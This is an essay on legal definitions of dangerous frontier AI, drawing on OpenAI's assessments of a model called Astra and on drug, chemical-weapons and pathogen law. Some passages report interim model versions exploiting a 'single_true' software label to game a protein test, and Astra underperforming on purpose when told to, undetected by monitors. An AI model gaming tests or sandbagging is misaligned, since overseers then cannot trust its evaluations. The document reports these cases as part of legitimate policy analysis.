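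It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed the framework's rule for a Critical model, which is to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 document contains no such standard, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. On 18 August the company was still promising to revise the framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after adding new security requirements, and later judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Outsiders can read about those safeguards but have no earlier standard to compare them with.

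### Precaution and the burden of proof

The August finding ("we cannot rule it out") is weaker than the September finding ("it meets the threshold"), because evidence can be compatible with a model being dangerous without showing that it is. In a law, the difference would matter most when one side has to prove its case.

Let p be the probability, on the available evidence, that a model is above the threshold. Let L be the cost of leaving a dangerous model unrestricted, and C the cost of restricting a safe one. The expected cost of doing nothing is pL, and the expected cost of restricting is (1 − p)C. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

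p > C ÷ (C + L)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the cut-off is 50 per cent, the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not". If missing a dangerous model is 19 times as harmful as the other mistake, the cut-off falls to 5 per cent. Nobody can measure p this precisely for a real model, but the formula helps explain why a reporting duty, where C is small, can rest on much weaker evidence than a ban.

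Suppose the tests in early August had implied a 30 per cent chance that Astra was Critical. If the government had to prove that Astra was Critical, it would lose, and Astra would be unrestricted until better evidence arrived. OpenAI would also lose if it had to prove that Astra was not Critical, because tests that leave a 30 per cent chance of serious danger fall well short of proving safety.

The developer has the model and most of the evidence, which is a reason to put the burden of proof on it, but that burden could be close to impossible to meet. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone may later find a better way to use it. Anthropic had similar difficulty in February 2026 when deciding whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that the model had not, but admitted that confidently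 ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A law that required developers to prove the absence of a dangerous capability before release might restrict nearly every frontier model, including many that were safe.

Putting the burden of proof on the government has the opposite weakness, because officials can't prove much about a model they haven't examined. It only makes sense if the law also gives them access to the model, the test records and enough time. A temporary restriction could provide the time. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional orders would have covered the 25 days between OpenAI's two findings.

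Companies have been willing to take precautions under uncertainty when they could bear the consequences. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help with weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). Such precaution has since become routine, with Anthropic treating Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and releasing Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same basis. This is sensible for a company that already has the safeguards, because settling the question might take more effort than applying them. But outsiders then learn little from "treated as CB-1" about how dangerous a particular model is.

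A legislature that wants companies to keep making precautionary findings should be careful about the consequences of making one. If a plaintiff could present the finding as an admission that the model was dangerous, or if it led directly to a ban, a company's lawyers would advise against making it. The legislature could specify that a precautionary finding is not an admission, while still requiring the safeguards that go with it.

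### Why assessors disagree

Two competent assessors can test the same model and appear to contradict each other. The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the seven hardest. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, whereas OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

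Both reports can be true. Irregular worked without access to the public internet, while OpenAI's experts allowed web access and long runs with many parallel agents. Irregular and OpenAI may also have meant different things by "hardened". If a law used that word without defining it, a developer could rely on Irregular's result and the government on OpenAI's. OpenAI's positive result should probably count for more if it is sound, but Irregular's result is still useful evidence of how reliably the model can break into such systems.

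Assessors can also disagree about how to score a test. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical problems in making a biological weapon, with an expert baseline of 80 per cent. Astra scored 63 per cent but refused many of the questions. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate, which raises the score to 90 per cent. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, excludes refused questions from its own scores. If the 63 per cent represents 38 correct answers and the adjustment added 16 refusals, SecureBio's method would give 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent.

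Astra is below the baseline on its raw answers and above it under either adjustment. OpenAI's approach makes sense for deciding whether to take precautions, because training a model to refuse doesn't remove its knowledge. It is less suitable as proof, because the model might have got some of the questions it refused wrong. After these adjustments, Astra exceeded the baseline on three of the four tests for the High level in biology, though OpenAI thinks two of the three may be saturated. OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High, and said that laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

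OpenAI and Anthropic could classify the same model differently even with identical evidence. OpenAI's High level in biology depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a model's classification doesn't fall when similar chatbots become widely available. For the next level, Critical, OpenAI asks whether a model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, while Anthropic's CB-2 threshold now depends on whether a model can replace such an expert. A model that gave a good virologist decisive help but was useless without her might be Critical at OpenAI and below CB-2 at Anthropic.

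Their levels also differ from the law's. OpenAI's framework concerns "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53 sets a lower threshold for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A model below OpenAI's High level could therefore still pose a catastrophic risk under California law. A legislature would need to check what harm a company's levels were meant to prevent before adopting them.

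### Interests and access

At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The people who make the final decision are therefore also responsible for revenue and release dates. In April 2026, Anthropic added some outside control by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request external reviews of the company's risk reports. The Trust must also approve the reviewers.

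The Astra case is some evidence that companies assessing their own models do not always avoid inconvenient findings. OpenAI applied its highest label to its own flagship, and the decision delayed training and led it to restrict the model's most advanced uses. A company can also have an interest in exaggerating, because a "critical" capability advertises the model to security customers. The conflict of interest may matter more after the finding, since a company can classify its model honestly and still decide that weak safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says it is very unclear how much assurance would satisfy the company's High standard for safeguards.

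Taking the decision away from developers changes the conflict of interest but does not remove it. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would pay the verifiers who examine them. Government officials may want a powerful model for their own agencies, or may be in a dispute with its developer, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic.

An outside assessor also needs much more access than a customer account provides. OpenAI gave SecureBio pre-release versions of Astra, including one it had trained not to refuse biology questions, and switched off its classifiers during capability tests.

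Records of what the model did are just as important as scores. One of OpenAI's protein tests gave models five candidates without telling them that exactly one was a true binder. When OpenAI read the transcripts, it found that some interim versions of the model had worked this out from a label in the software that contained the phrase "single_true". An outsider who received only the scores couldn't have discovered this.

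Even with full access, an assessor may not be able to tell what a model can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could underperform on purpose, when testers told it to, without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI has not found that Astra does this without being told. But an assessor who has to certify that a model lacks an ability can't rely on its written reasoning alone, so the framework uses a cautious upper bound on what such a model can do.

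### Notice to the developer

A developer can calculate its training compute in advance, but OpenAI learned that Astra might be Critical only after it had built a working version. Some of the duties for Critical models apply to the period before anyone could have known the model's level. If a law required encrypted weights and isolated computers from the first day of training for every Critical model, a developer might learn months later that it had been breaking the law since training began.

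The simplest solution is for duties to begin when assessors make the finding, with a short period to comply. OpenAI applied roughly this rule to itself when it paused the work that fell short of its new controls and let the rest continue. A penalty, especially a criminal one, would be much harder to justify for conduct before the finding, since the developer could not have known which rules applied.

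But if duties start only at the finding, early versions of a dangerous model are less protected, and a thief could steal one before the tests are complete. OpenAI's framework addresses this risk with forecasts. The company starts work on safeguards if a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and it had previously planned as though each new model could reach the High capability level. A company can reasonably use forecasts for its own planning, but they are a poor basis for penalties because two careful developers could forecast differently. For early duties such as protecting model weights, a legislature might do better to use a compute threshold.

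A model's status can also change after release if someone other than the developer builds a better harness. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can respond by restricting access. If the developer has published the weights, it can no longer do this, so a later finding could reasonably require it to warn people or help defenders, but not to recall the model.

### Revising a standard in the United States

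An assessor can apply an existing standard to new evidence, but sometimes the standard itself is wrong, and someone may need to add a danger or lower a threshold that dangerous models can now fall below. If the standard is in an American regulation, the agency must normally complete the notice-and-comment process before the change binds anyone. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites estimates from several agencies that range from six months to more than four years. The average is about 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration.

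If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls about 1.7-fold in six months and 47-fold in three and a half years. If an agency proposed a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and took three and a half years to bring it into effect, about 2 × 10²⁴ operations would by then be enough for the same capability. The export agency's repeated revisions of its MTOPS limits for supercomputers had the same problem.

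An agency can move faster by skipping some or all of the process for "good cause" if following it would be impracticable or against the public interest, for instance in a national security emergency. In 1992 a federal appeals court accepted that officials could set weekly limits on sales of farm produce this way, because they couldn't predict the weather and the market far enough ahead. An agency could argue that AI capabilities are similarly unpredictable, though it would be safer if Congress said so. Congress can also authorize interim rules that take effect before the comments come in, or require updates on a fixed schedule.

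An agency can't avoid the delay by adopting "the latest version" of an outside test because, as Van Arsdale and Frazier explain, a regulation that incorporates a technical standard must name a particular version. Congress has more freedom. It made an industry toy safety standard binding and told the Consumer Product Safety Commission to incorporate later revisions, and it could do the same for a set of AI evaluations. Whoever maintained the evaluations would then have considerable power over the law.

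Changing a standard quickly is of little use if the agency lacks authority for the change. The dispute over "small electric motors" shows what a court would examine after *Loper Bright* (2024). Congress had defined the term by reference to a manufacturers' standard from 1987, and the Department of Energy took the view that this definition covered motors up to three horsepower. That view might persuade a court today, but it would not bind the judges.

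The result would be different if Congress had written "small electric motors, as the Secretary defines them by rule". The court would then ask whether the Secretary had stayed within the power that Congress gave him and had explained his choice. It would probably uphold a cutoff of three horsepower, but it would reject one of 300 because no sensible meaning of "small" includes a motor that powerful. Pesticide law has a real provision of this kind, which defines "pest" to include any organism that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency declares to be one.

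Whether a particular motor produces 2.5 horsepower is a question of fact, and *Loper Bright* did not end judges' deference to agencies on facts. If a statute covered models that can attack "hardened" systems, a court would decide what "hardened" means, but it would give considerable weight to a well-supported finding that Astra had broken into a particular browser. Much of an assessor's work consists of factual findings like this. Drafters can help by expressly giving the agency power to resolve disputes about meaning.

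*Loper Bright* also made it harder for an agency to change its interpretation of a statute. Under the old doctrine, an agency could replace one reasonable reading of an ambiguous word with another as circumstances changed. Now, once a court has settled the best meaning, the agency must follow it until Congress amends the statute. The first lawsuit over an ambiguous term could therefore end an AI regulator's ability to reinterpret it.

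The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle. It requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress before it exercises power over a matter of great economic or political significance. Van Arsdale and Frazier think a definition of frontier AI could plausibly count as such a matter. An agency would face little legal risk in adjusting a threshold that covers five companies, but much more if it used an old, unrelated statute to license the whole industry. Courts do often give the executive more latitude on national security. The related non-delegation doctrine requires Congress to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts have applied this test leniently, but a statute that simply told an agency to "regulate dangerous AI" would invite a challenge.

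### Brussels and Sacramento

Article 51(3) of the AI Act expressly allows the European Commission to amend the thresholds for models with systemic risk, including the 10²⁵ figure, and to "supplement benchmarks and indicators" as technology develops. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that the Act mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission can therefore lower the threshold when efficient models fall below it, which the FRONTIER Act would not let its Under Secretary do. The Commission can also raise the threshold if ordinary models begin to exceed it.

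The Commission makes these changes through delegated acts, which are legislation it adopts under powers granted by the EU's legislators. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. So a change can take effect within about six months of adoption, plus the time the Commission needs to prepare it. The Commission cannot change the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities this way, so if comparing models with the most advanced ones turned out to be the wrong test, the EU would have to amend the Act.

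California's SB 53 lets state officials recommend changes to its definitions but not make them. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The legislature must then pass a bill for any change to take effect. Most California bills take effect on 1 January of the following year, so a change would usually take about twelve months even if the legislature acted promptly. If the bill stalled, the 10²⁶ threshold would stay in place indefinitely. The advantage of requiring a bill is that elected representatives decide who bears the law's duties, and nobody can later argue that an agency exceeded its authority.

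| Who acts | What they can change | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| US agency, ordinary rulemaking | Whatever its statute authorizes | Six months to over four years |
| European Commission, Article 51(3) | Thresholds, benchmarks and indicators | Up to six months after adoption |
| California Department of Technology | Nothing directly, since it only recommends | About a year if the legislature agrees |
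| A developer, for its own levels | Any level, including what it means | Days or weeks |

Developers can change their standards much faster than any of these officials can. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between 24 February and 26 May 2026. Such changes can have legal effects because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework with their own capability thresholds and follow it. In May, OpenAI (2026) released a document explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for both.

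A company in California that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need the state's permission. So it could raise a threshold just before deciding whether a new model had crossed it. The legislature could prevent this, while still letting companies change their thresholds, by requiring a company to apply the old threshold to any model already in training when it announced the change.

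## How drug, chemical weapons and pathogen research law define danger

Lawmakers had to choose between lists and general definitions of danger long before frontier models existed. American drug law began with a list of substances and added a general test after chemists found ways around the list. The Chemical Weapons Convention has had both a list and a general definition from the start. American policy on pathogen research has moved from listing microbes towards judging what an experiment might produce.

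### Drug schedules and near copies

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, such as heroin. Schedule II drugs, such as fentanyl, also have a high potential for abuse, but doctors can prescribe them. The schedules are easy to apply because a laboratory can identify a compound and anyone can look up which schedule it is in.

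But a chemist can change a listed molecule slightly and keep its effect, much as Nvidia redesigned its chips to stay within export limits. The new compound is legal until officials add it to a schedule, and by then the chemist may be making another.

Congress responded with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. Under this act, courts treat an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if it is an "analogue" and the seller intends people to consume it. The Supreme Court quoted the definition in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), which FindLaw reproduces. It has three parts:

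- the substance's chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a Schedule I or II drug;
- its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to that of such a drug, or greater;
- the seller claims or intends that it will have such an effect.

Because the last two parts are joined by "or", someone could read the definition as requiring only one of the three. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado pointed out that alcohol and caffeine might count as analogues under that reading. In *McFadden*, the government accepted that it had to prove a similar structure as well as a similar effect, whether real, intended or claimed. The Supreme Court assumed this was right without deciding it, so 29 years after the act passed, the Court still had not settled how many parts of the definition a prosecutor must prove.

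The words "substantially similar" are also hard to apply, because chemistry has no standard measure of similarity. In the *Forbes* case, scientists disagreed about whether the compound alphaethyltryptamine was close enough in structure to the listed drugs. The judge held that the definition was too vague to apply to that compound, although other courts have generally upheld the act.

### What Stephen McFadden had to know

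McFadden supplied a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, with "bath salts", white powders that he compared to cocaine and crystal meth. The powders contained stimulants that prosecutors treated as analogues. Some of McFadden's labels said the product was "not for human consumption", and others said it contained no analogues of certain listed drugs. He had taken this language from the act.

A jury convicted him on nine counts, but the Supreme Court ruled that the trial judge had not told the jury everything it needed to find. The government must prove that a defendant knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. It can do this by showing that he knew the substance was illegal under the federal drug laws, even if he didn't know what it was. Or it can show that he knew which analogue he had, including the features that make it one, even if he had never heard of the act. The justices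 sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the mistake had affected the verdict.

McFadden had also argued that the act would be unconstitutionally vague unless the Court adopted his stricter reading. The Court answered that the statute was unambiguous, and that a knowledge requirement reduces concerns about vagueness in any case. This answer works well for a dealer who advertises his powder as a cocaine substitute, but less well for an honest chemist with a new compound, who may know its structure and effects exactly and still be unable to predict whether a jury will call them "substantially similar".

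An official can make this kind of comparison before anyone sells the product. Van Arsdale and Frazier point out that the Food and Drug Administration approves generic medicines by comparing them with drugs it has already approved. The manufacturer submits its evidence of similarity and learns the result before going to market. The Analogue Act has no such procedure, so sellers learn at trial whether their product counts as an analogue.

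### Fentanyl-related substances as a class

The government wanted to control the relatives of fentanyl with a definition broader than a list and more precise than the Analogue Act. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) placed the whole class in Schedule I by temporary emergency order on 6 February 2018. The U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) made this permanent on 16 July 2025 and kept the order's definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances*.

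The definition describes five ways of modifying the fentanyl molecule, such as replacing one of its rings with another or attaching certain groups of atoms at particular places. A substance belongs to the class if it differs from fentanyl by one or more of these changes, unless it is already on a schedule under its own name. If a chemist had ten options for each modification and could also leave any part unchanged, there would be 11⁵ − 1, or 161,050, possible compounds, far more than officials could add to the schedules one at a time.

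The Attorney General may publish a list of compounds that meet the definition. The list gives people notice, but a compound missing from it is still illegal if it meets the definition.

A chemist can tell from a diagram of a molecule whether it meets the definition, so the definition is much more certain than "substantially similar". But it is over-inclusive, because nobody has to show that a compound acts like fentanyl. A harmless compound, or one that might lead to an overdose treatment, gets the same status as a deadly one. Congress partly made up for this by easing the rules for research. A scientist with an existing registration for Schedule I or II research can begin certain government-backed studies 30 days after notifying the Attorney General.

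The class is also under-inclusive, since a chemist can start from a different molecule. Nitazenes, for example, are a family of synthetic opioids not built on fentanyl. Prosecutors can still use the Analogue Act for drugs outside the class, so American drug law now has named substances, a class defined by structure and a general test of similarity. Each covers some of what the previous one misses, but its limits are less certain.

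### Chemical weapons and the general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, starts with a general definition. Article II, in the text published by the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on living processes can kill people or animals, incapacitate them temporarily or harm them permanently. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

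Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion, whether a toxic chemical counts as a weapon depends on its intended use. Armies used phosgene as a poison gas in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. A tank of phosgene is a chemical weapon if its owner intends to gas people with it, but not if he intends to make plastic. Similarly, police may use tear gas against rioters, but the treaty forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare.

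The Convention also has three schedules of named chemicals, which determine what countries must declare and what inspectors routinely check. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as sarin, and a country may hold no more than a tonne of them in total for permitted purposes. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large amounts, such as phosgene. Definitions, declarations and permitted activities each have their own article, according to the outline by the OPCW, the organization that carries out the inspections. A country must make its first declarations within 30 days of the treaty taking effect there.

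The general definition determines what is forbidden, and inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look first. A chemical missing from the schedules may escape routine inspection, but using it as a weapon is still illegal. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok nerve agent that was not on any schedule. The general definition already covered it as a chemical weapon. Member countries later added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, effective in 2020, to bring them under declaration and inspection. Chlorine remains unscheduled because the world uses enormous quantities of it to treat water and make other chemicals, but dropping it on a town still violates the treaty.

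The drawback of the general definition is that someone has to establish a chemical's purpose. An inspector can measure what is in a tank but has to infer what it is for. The condition about quantities helps, because a laboratory that tests gas masks can easily explain having a few grams of nerve agent but not several tonnes. It helps less with a common industrial chemical such as phosgene, because a plant that uses it to make plastics could also divert a little.

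The definition works between governments, which mostly argue about armies and stockpiles, but it proved too broad for prosecuting individuals. The American statute that carries out the treaty uses nearly the same words, and prosecutors used it to charge Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritating chemicals on the door and mailbox of a woman who was having an affair with her husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Read literally, the statute covered Bond, because she had used a toxic chemical to hurt someone. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to read it that way without a clearer sign that Congress wanted to reach ordinary local crimes, though three justices thought the words plainly covered her.

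### From listed microbes to expected outcomes

American law on dangerous microbes also relies on a list. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, laboratories must register before they possess, use or transfer certain pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties governs laboratory safety, though it describes this programme as a partial exception. Most other federal rules are conditions on government funding and generally do not apply to private research.

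A list of microbes leaves out what scientists do to them. The US government's 2012 policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning legitimate research whose results someone could easily misuse, therefore covered only research that involved both one of 15 agents and one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a vaccine ineffective. No coronavirus was among the 15, although SARS had killed nearly 800 people a decade earlier. A separate framework in 2017 covered enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic, wherever they came from.

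The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined these approaches. Its Category 1 had a much longer list of agents and nine experimental outcomes, and also required a judgement that someone could misuse the results, with little or no modification, to cause serious harm. Category 2 had no fixed list and covered work with any pathogen likely to spread widely and cause significant disease in people, or any that scientists might turn into such a pathogen.

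Both categories depended on what was "reasonably anticipated". The policy defined this as an outcome that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", and excluded outcomes that were possible but highly unlikely. The definition depended only on an outcome's probability, not its severity. If an experiment had a 1 in 500 chance of creating a virus that kills a million people, the expected loss would be 2,000 lives, but experts might call the outcome highly unlikely and conclude that the policy didn't apply.

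President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order targeted "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning research that makes a pathogen or toxin more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could have significant consequences for society. It gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but they took more than 14 months.

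### The 2026 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, describes itself as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. It applies to any biological agent that can cause harm. Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research, which the policy defines as work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The order had covered only research that sought or achieved such an outcome, so the policy's wording about risk adds research by scientists who neither want nor expect one.

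A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially result" in one of the outcomes. An agency can fund this work only after an independent body confirms that it isn't the prohibited kind. Whether work is banned or reviewed therefore depends on the difference between "a substantial risk" and "could potentially", but the policy defines neither phrase. It does define "has the potential", in almost the same words that the 2024 policy used for "reasonably anticipated", but neither category's definition uses "has the potential".

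ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, says on its web page *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the policy replaces complex and subjective rules with a "single, clear standard". Many scientists disagree. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports a comment from Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has argued for tighter controls, that officials could implement the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, objects that the policy's broad definitions could stop research the country needs to respond to outbreaks.

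The uncertainty matters because of the penalties. A lead scientist must attest in writing whether a project falls into either category. If she later fails to recognize and report that her work has become dangerous gain-of-function research, she can lose her federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. She can be penalized even if she didn't realize what her work had become, whereas prosecutors had to prove that McFadden knew what he was dealing with. The stricter rule is easier to defend because losing a grant is much less serious than going to prison, but it could still lead cautious researchers to avoid useful work close to either category.

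Supporters think a list would be worse. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, praises the case-by-case review, arguing that no number of lists can cover every experiment biologists will think of. One example is mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. They could not have been on a list of known pathogens because nobody has made one. The policy covers them under its general test, and a footnote names them to remove any doubt.

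RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends keeping the definition but giving reviewers objective criteria for applying it. This would make their decisions more consistent, but it would also bring back some of the rigidity of a list, depending on how much freedom reviewers had to depart from the criteria.

The select agent rules remain in force alongside the new policy. A laboratory can therefore look up whether it needs to register a microbe, but what it may do with federal money depends on the judgement about outcomes. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that implementation was due in mid-November 2026. Research institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review groups. The order suspends federally funded work that may count as gain-of-function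 research until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists. The ban does not apply to privately funded research, but officials are considering whether to extend it.

Purely computational work is also mostly outside the ban. A scientist can use software to design a new virus unless the project involves a listed foreign country, institution or person. But the policy applies once she proposes to make the virus. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor how AI changes this kind of research.

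The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has proposed a similar change to its laboratory safety rules. For nearly 50 years, these rules have covered research with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material that scientists have cut and joined. Because this scope depends on a technique, it could miss a dangerous experiment that used a different one. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the rules to all biohazards. Comments closed on 19 October.

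### Where the comparison with AI stops

Van Arsdale and Frazier suggest the Select Agent Program as a possible guide for frontier AI because it regulates laboratories as well as the technology they use. They add that its inspections are often slow and that it often fails to prioritize the riskiest activities. A deeper problem with borrowing from drug, chemical weapons and pathogen law is that the things these laws regulate are easier to identify than frontier AI and change more slowly.

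A molecule has the same structure wherever it is found. An official could identify a model just as exactly by its parameters, but would learn much less from them, because what a model can do also depends on its harness, inference compute and safeguards. Similarity between parameters is also a poor guide to capability. A fine-tuned copy may have almost the same parameters as the original but be far better at virology, and two models with completely different parameters may be about equally capable. A version of the Analogue Act for AI would therefore have to rely almost entirely on similar effects, which have to be tested. A drug's effects also vary with the dose and the person taking it, but giving a weak model better tools can make it strong, and drugs have no equivalent.

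Anyone who downloads an AI model can train it further, whereas fentanyl doesn't become more potent after it is sold. Pathogens are a closer comparison because they mutate and experiments can change them unexpectedly. The 2026 policy therefore requires scientists to reassess their work continuously. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop at once and notify officials within 24 hours. An AI company could follow a similar rule for its own work, but not for copies of a model whose weights it has already published.

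The general purpose criterion transfers even less well to AI. The owner of a tank of phosgene usually has one main purpose for it, and the amount is evidence of that purpose. A model's developer has the lawful purpose of selling a useful product, while its millions of users have their own purposes. A law based on the developer's purpose would exempt nearly every commercial model, however dangerous. The condition about quantities wouldn't help, because one copy of a model can serve everyone and making another costs almost nothing. The criterion could still work in a law about users, such as one that punishes people for using a model to prepare an attack.

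The knowledge requirement from *McFadden* would work differently for AI developers. A drug dealer generally knows what his product does because he is selling its effects, but a developer may not know that its model can help someone make a weapon until it runs the right tests. If the law punished only developers who knew about a dangerous capability, a company could avoid punishment by not testing, so the law would also need to impose a duty to test.

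## The argument against activity-specific definitions and the replies to it

A legislature could define a dangerous model as one that passes a named test, such as a simulated attack on a company network. The argument against using such a test as a general definition has five premises:

1. A general definition must treat equally dangerous models alike, and must keep doing so as technology changes. (This concerns what law requires.)
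2. An activity-specific test measures performance at one task under set conditions. (This is true by definition.)
3. A model's performance at the task also varies with conditions that the definition leaves out, such as a better harness or a larger compute budget. (Empirical.)
4. Performance at one task does not settle how well the model would do at other dangerous tasks, or how much harm would follow. (Empirical.)
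5. The tasks that matter change over time, and so do the models and tools that officials compare a new model with. (Empirical.)

If all five are true, no activity-specific test is a general and stable definition of dangerous capability.

The empirical premises are well supported. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a set of puzzle games with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack but did not achieve the most serious outcome in any of 41 browser tasks. In a laboratory trial, language models gave novices no clear advantage. At least five models had completed the simulated network attack by August 2026, four months after AISI reported the first to do so.

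Some notation helps to show why leaving out conditions leads to unequal treatment. Let s(m, e) be the rate at which model m succeeds at a task under conditions e, which include the harness and the compute budget. A statute fixes the conditions at e₀ and asks whether s(m, e₀) reaches a pass mark. An attacker can choose any conditions from the set E(t) available at time t, so the danger depends on the best of them:

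max s(m, e), for e in E(t)

If the attacker could also use e₀, this maximum is at least as high as the statutory score. E(t) grows as people publish better harnesses and compute gets cheaper, so for a given model the gap between the two scores can widen but not narrow. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones, so two models with the same statutory score can have very different gaps.

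The premise about what law requires is easier to dispute, because courts offer little protection against an outdated definition and a legislature doesn't have to want a general one. The premise is more convincing if it is limited to laws meant to cover dangerous models in general, whose definitions have to treat like models alike and keep doing so over time.

### Imperfect proxies in other laws

Legislators could accept all five premises and still use the test, because the law often relies on measures that fit their purpose imperfectly. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, oppose using model properties to decide whom a law covers, but concede that using a proxy is in itself "no objection". LawAI points out that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour instead of 66 is somewhat arbitrary, and governments set speed limits anyway. Even *The Governance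 Misspecification Problem*, an article about rules that fail because of their proxies, prefers "no vehicles in the park" to a rule against unreasonably annoying or endangering visitors, partly because it is easier to follow and enforce.

The same article shows how much this defence depends on the technology staying roughly the same. Congress wrote the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 because it expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes. The act added royalties to the price of equipment that made digital copies of music, but its definition of a digital musical recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court ruled that the act didn't cover it, because the Rio copied music from hard drives. The court acknowledged that this reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

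Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011 with the first American law on driverless cars. The law's definition of an autonomous vehicle technically included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, so the legislature had to repeal it and write another.

These are cases of failure, so they can't show how often proxies fail. Speed limits have lasted better because the relation between speed and danger changes slowly, whereas the relation between a test score and danger can change as soon as someone publishes a better harness. An activity-specific test can therefore be a reasonable proxy in law if somebody regularly checks that it still tracks the danger and has the power to replace it, but it is a poor choice for a statute that nobody expects to amend.

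### Several narrow tests instead of one definition

Perhaps a legislature doesn't need a general definition. The harms that legislators fear most, such as hacking, making pathogens and evading shutdown, form a short list, and a law could have a separate test for each. A model that passed any of the tests would count as dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on independent audits of AI companies, raises a similar possibility, in which crossing either a threshold for general capabilities or any of several thresholds for particular kinds of risk would trigger an audit.

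More tests can also make it less likely that a dangerous model goes undetected. If one hacking test misses 30 per cent of the models that are dangerous in that way, three independent tests together miss only 2.7 per cent (0.3³). But tests in the same statute are unlikely to be independent. If all three use the same weak harness, they will tend to miss the same models. Extra tests also wrongly flag more harmless models. If each of ten independent tests flags 5 per cent of them, together they flag about 40 per cent.

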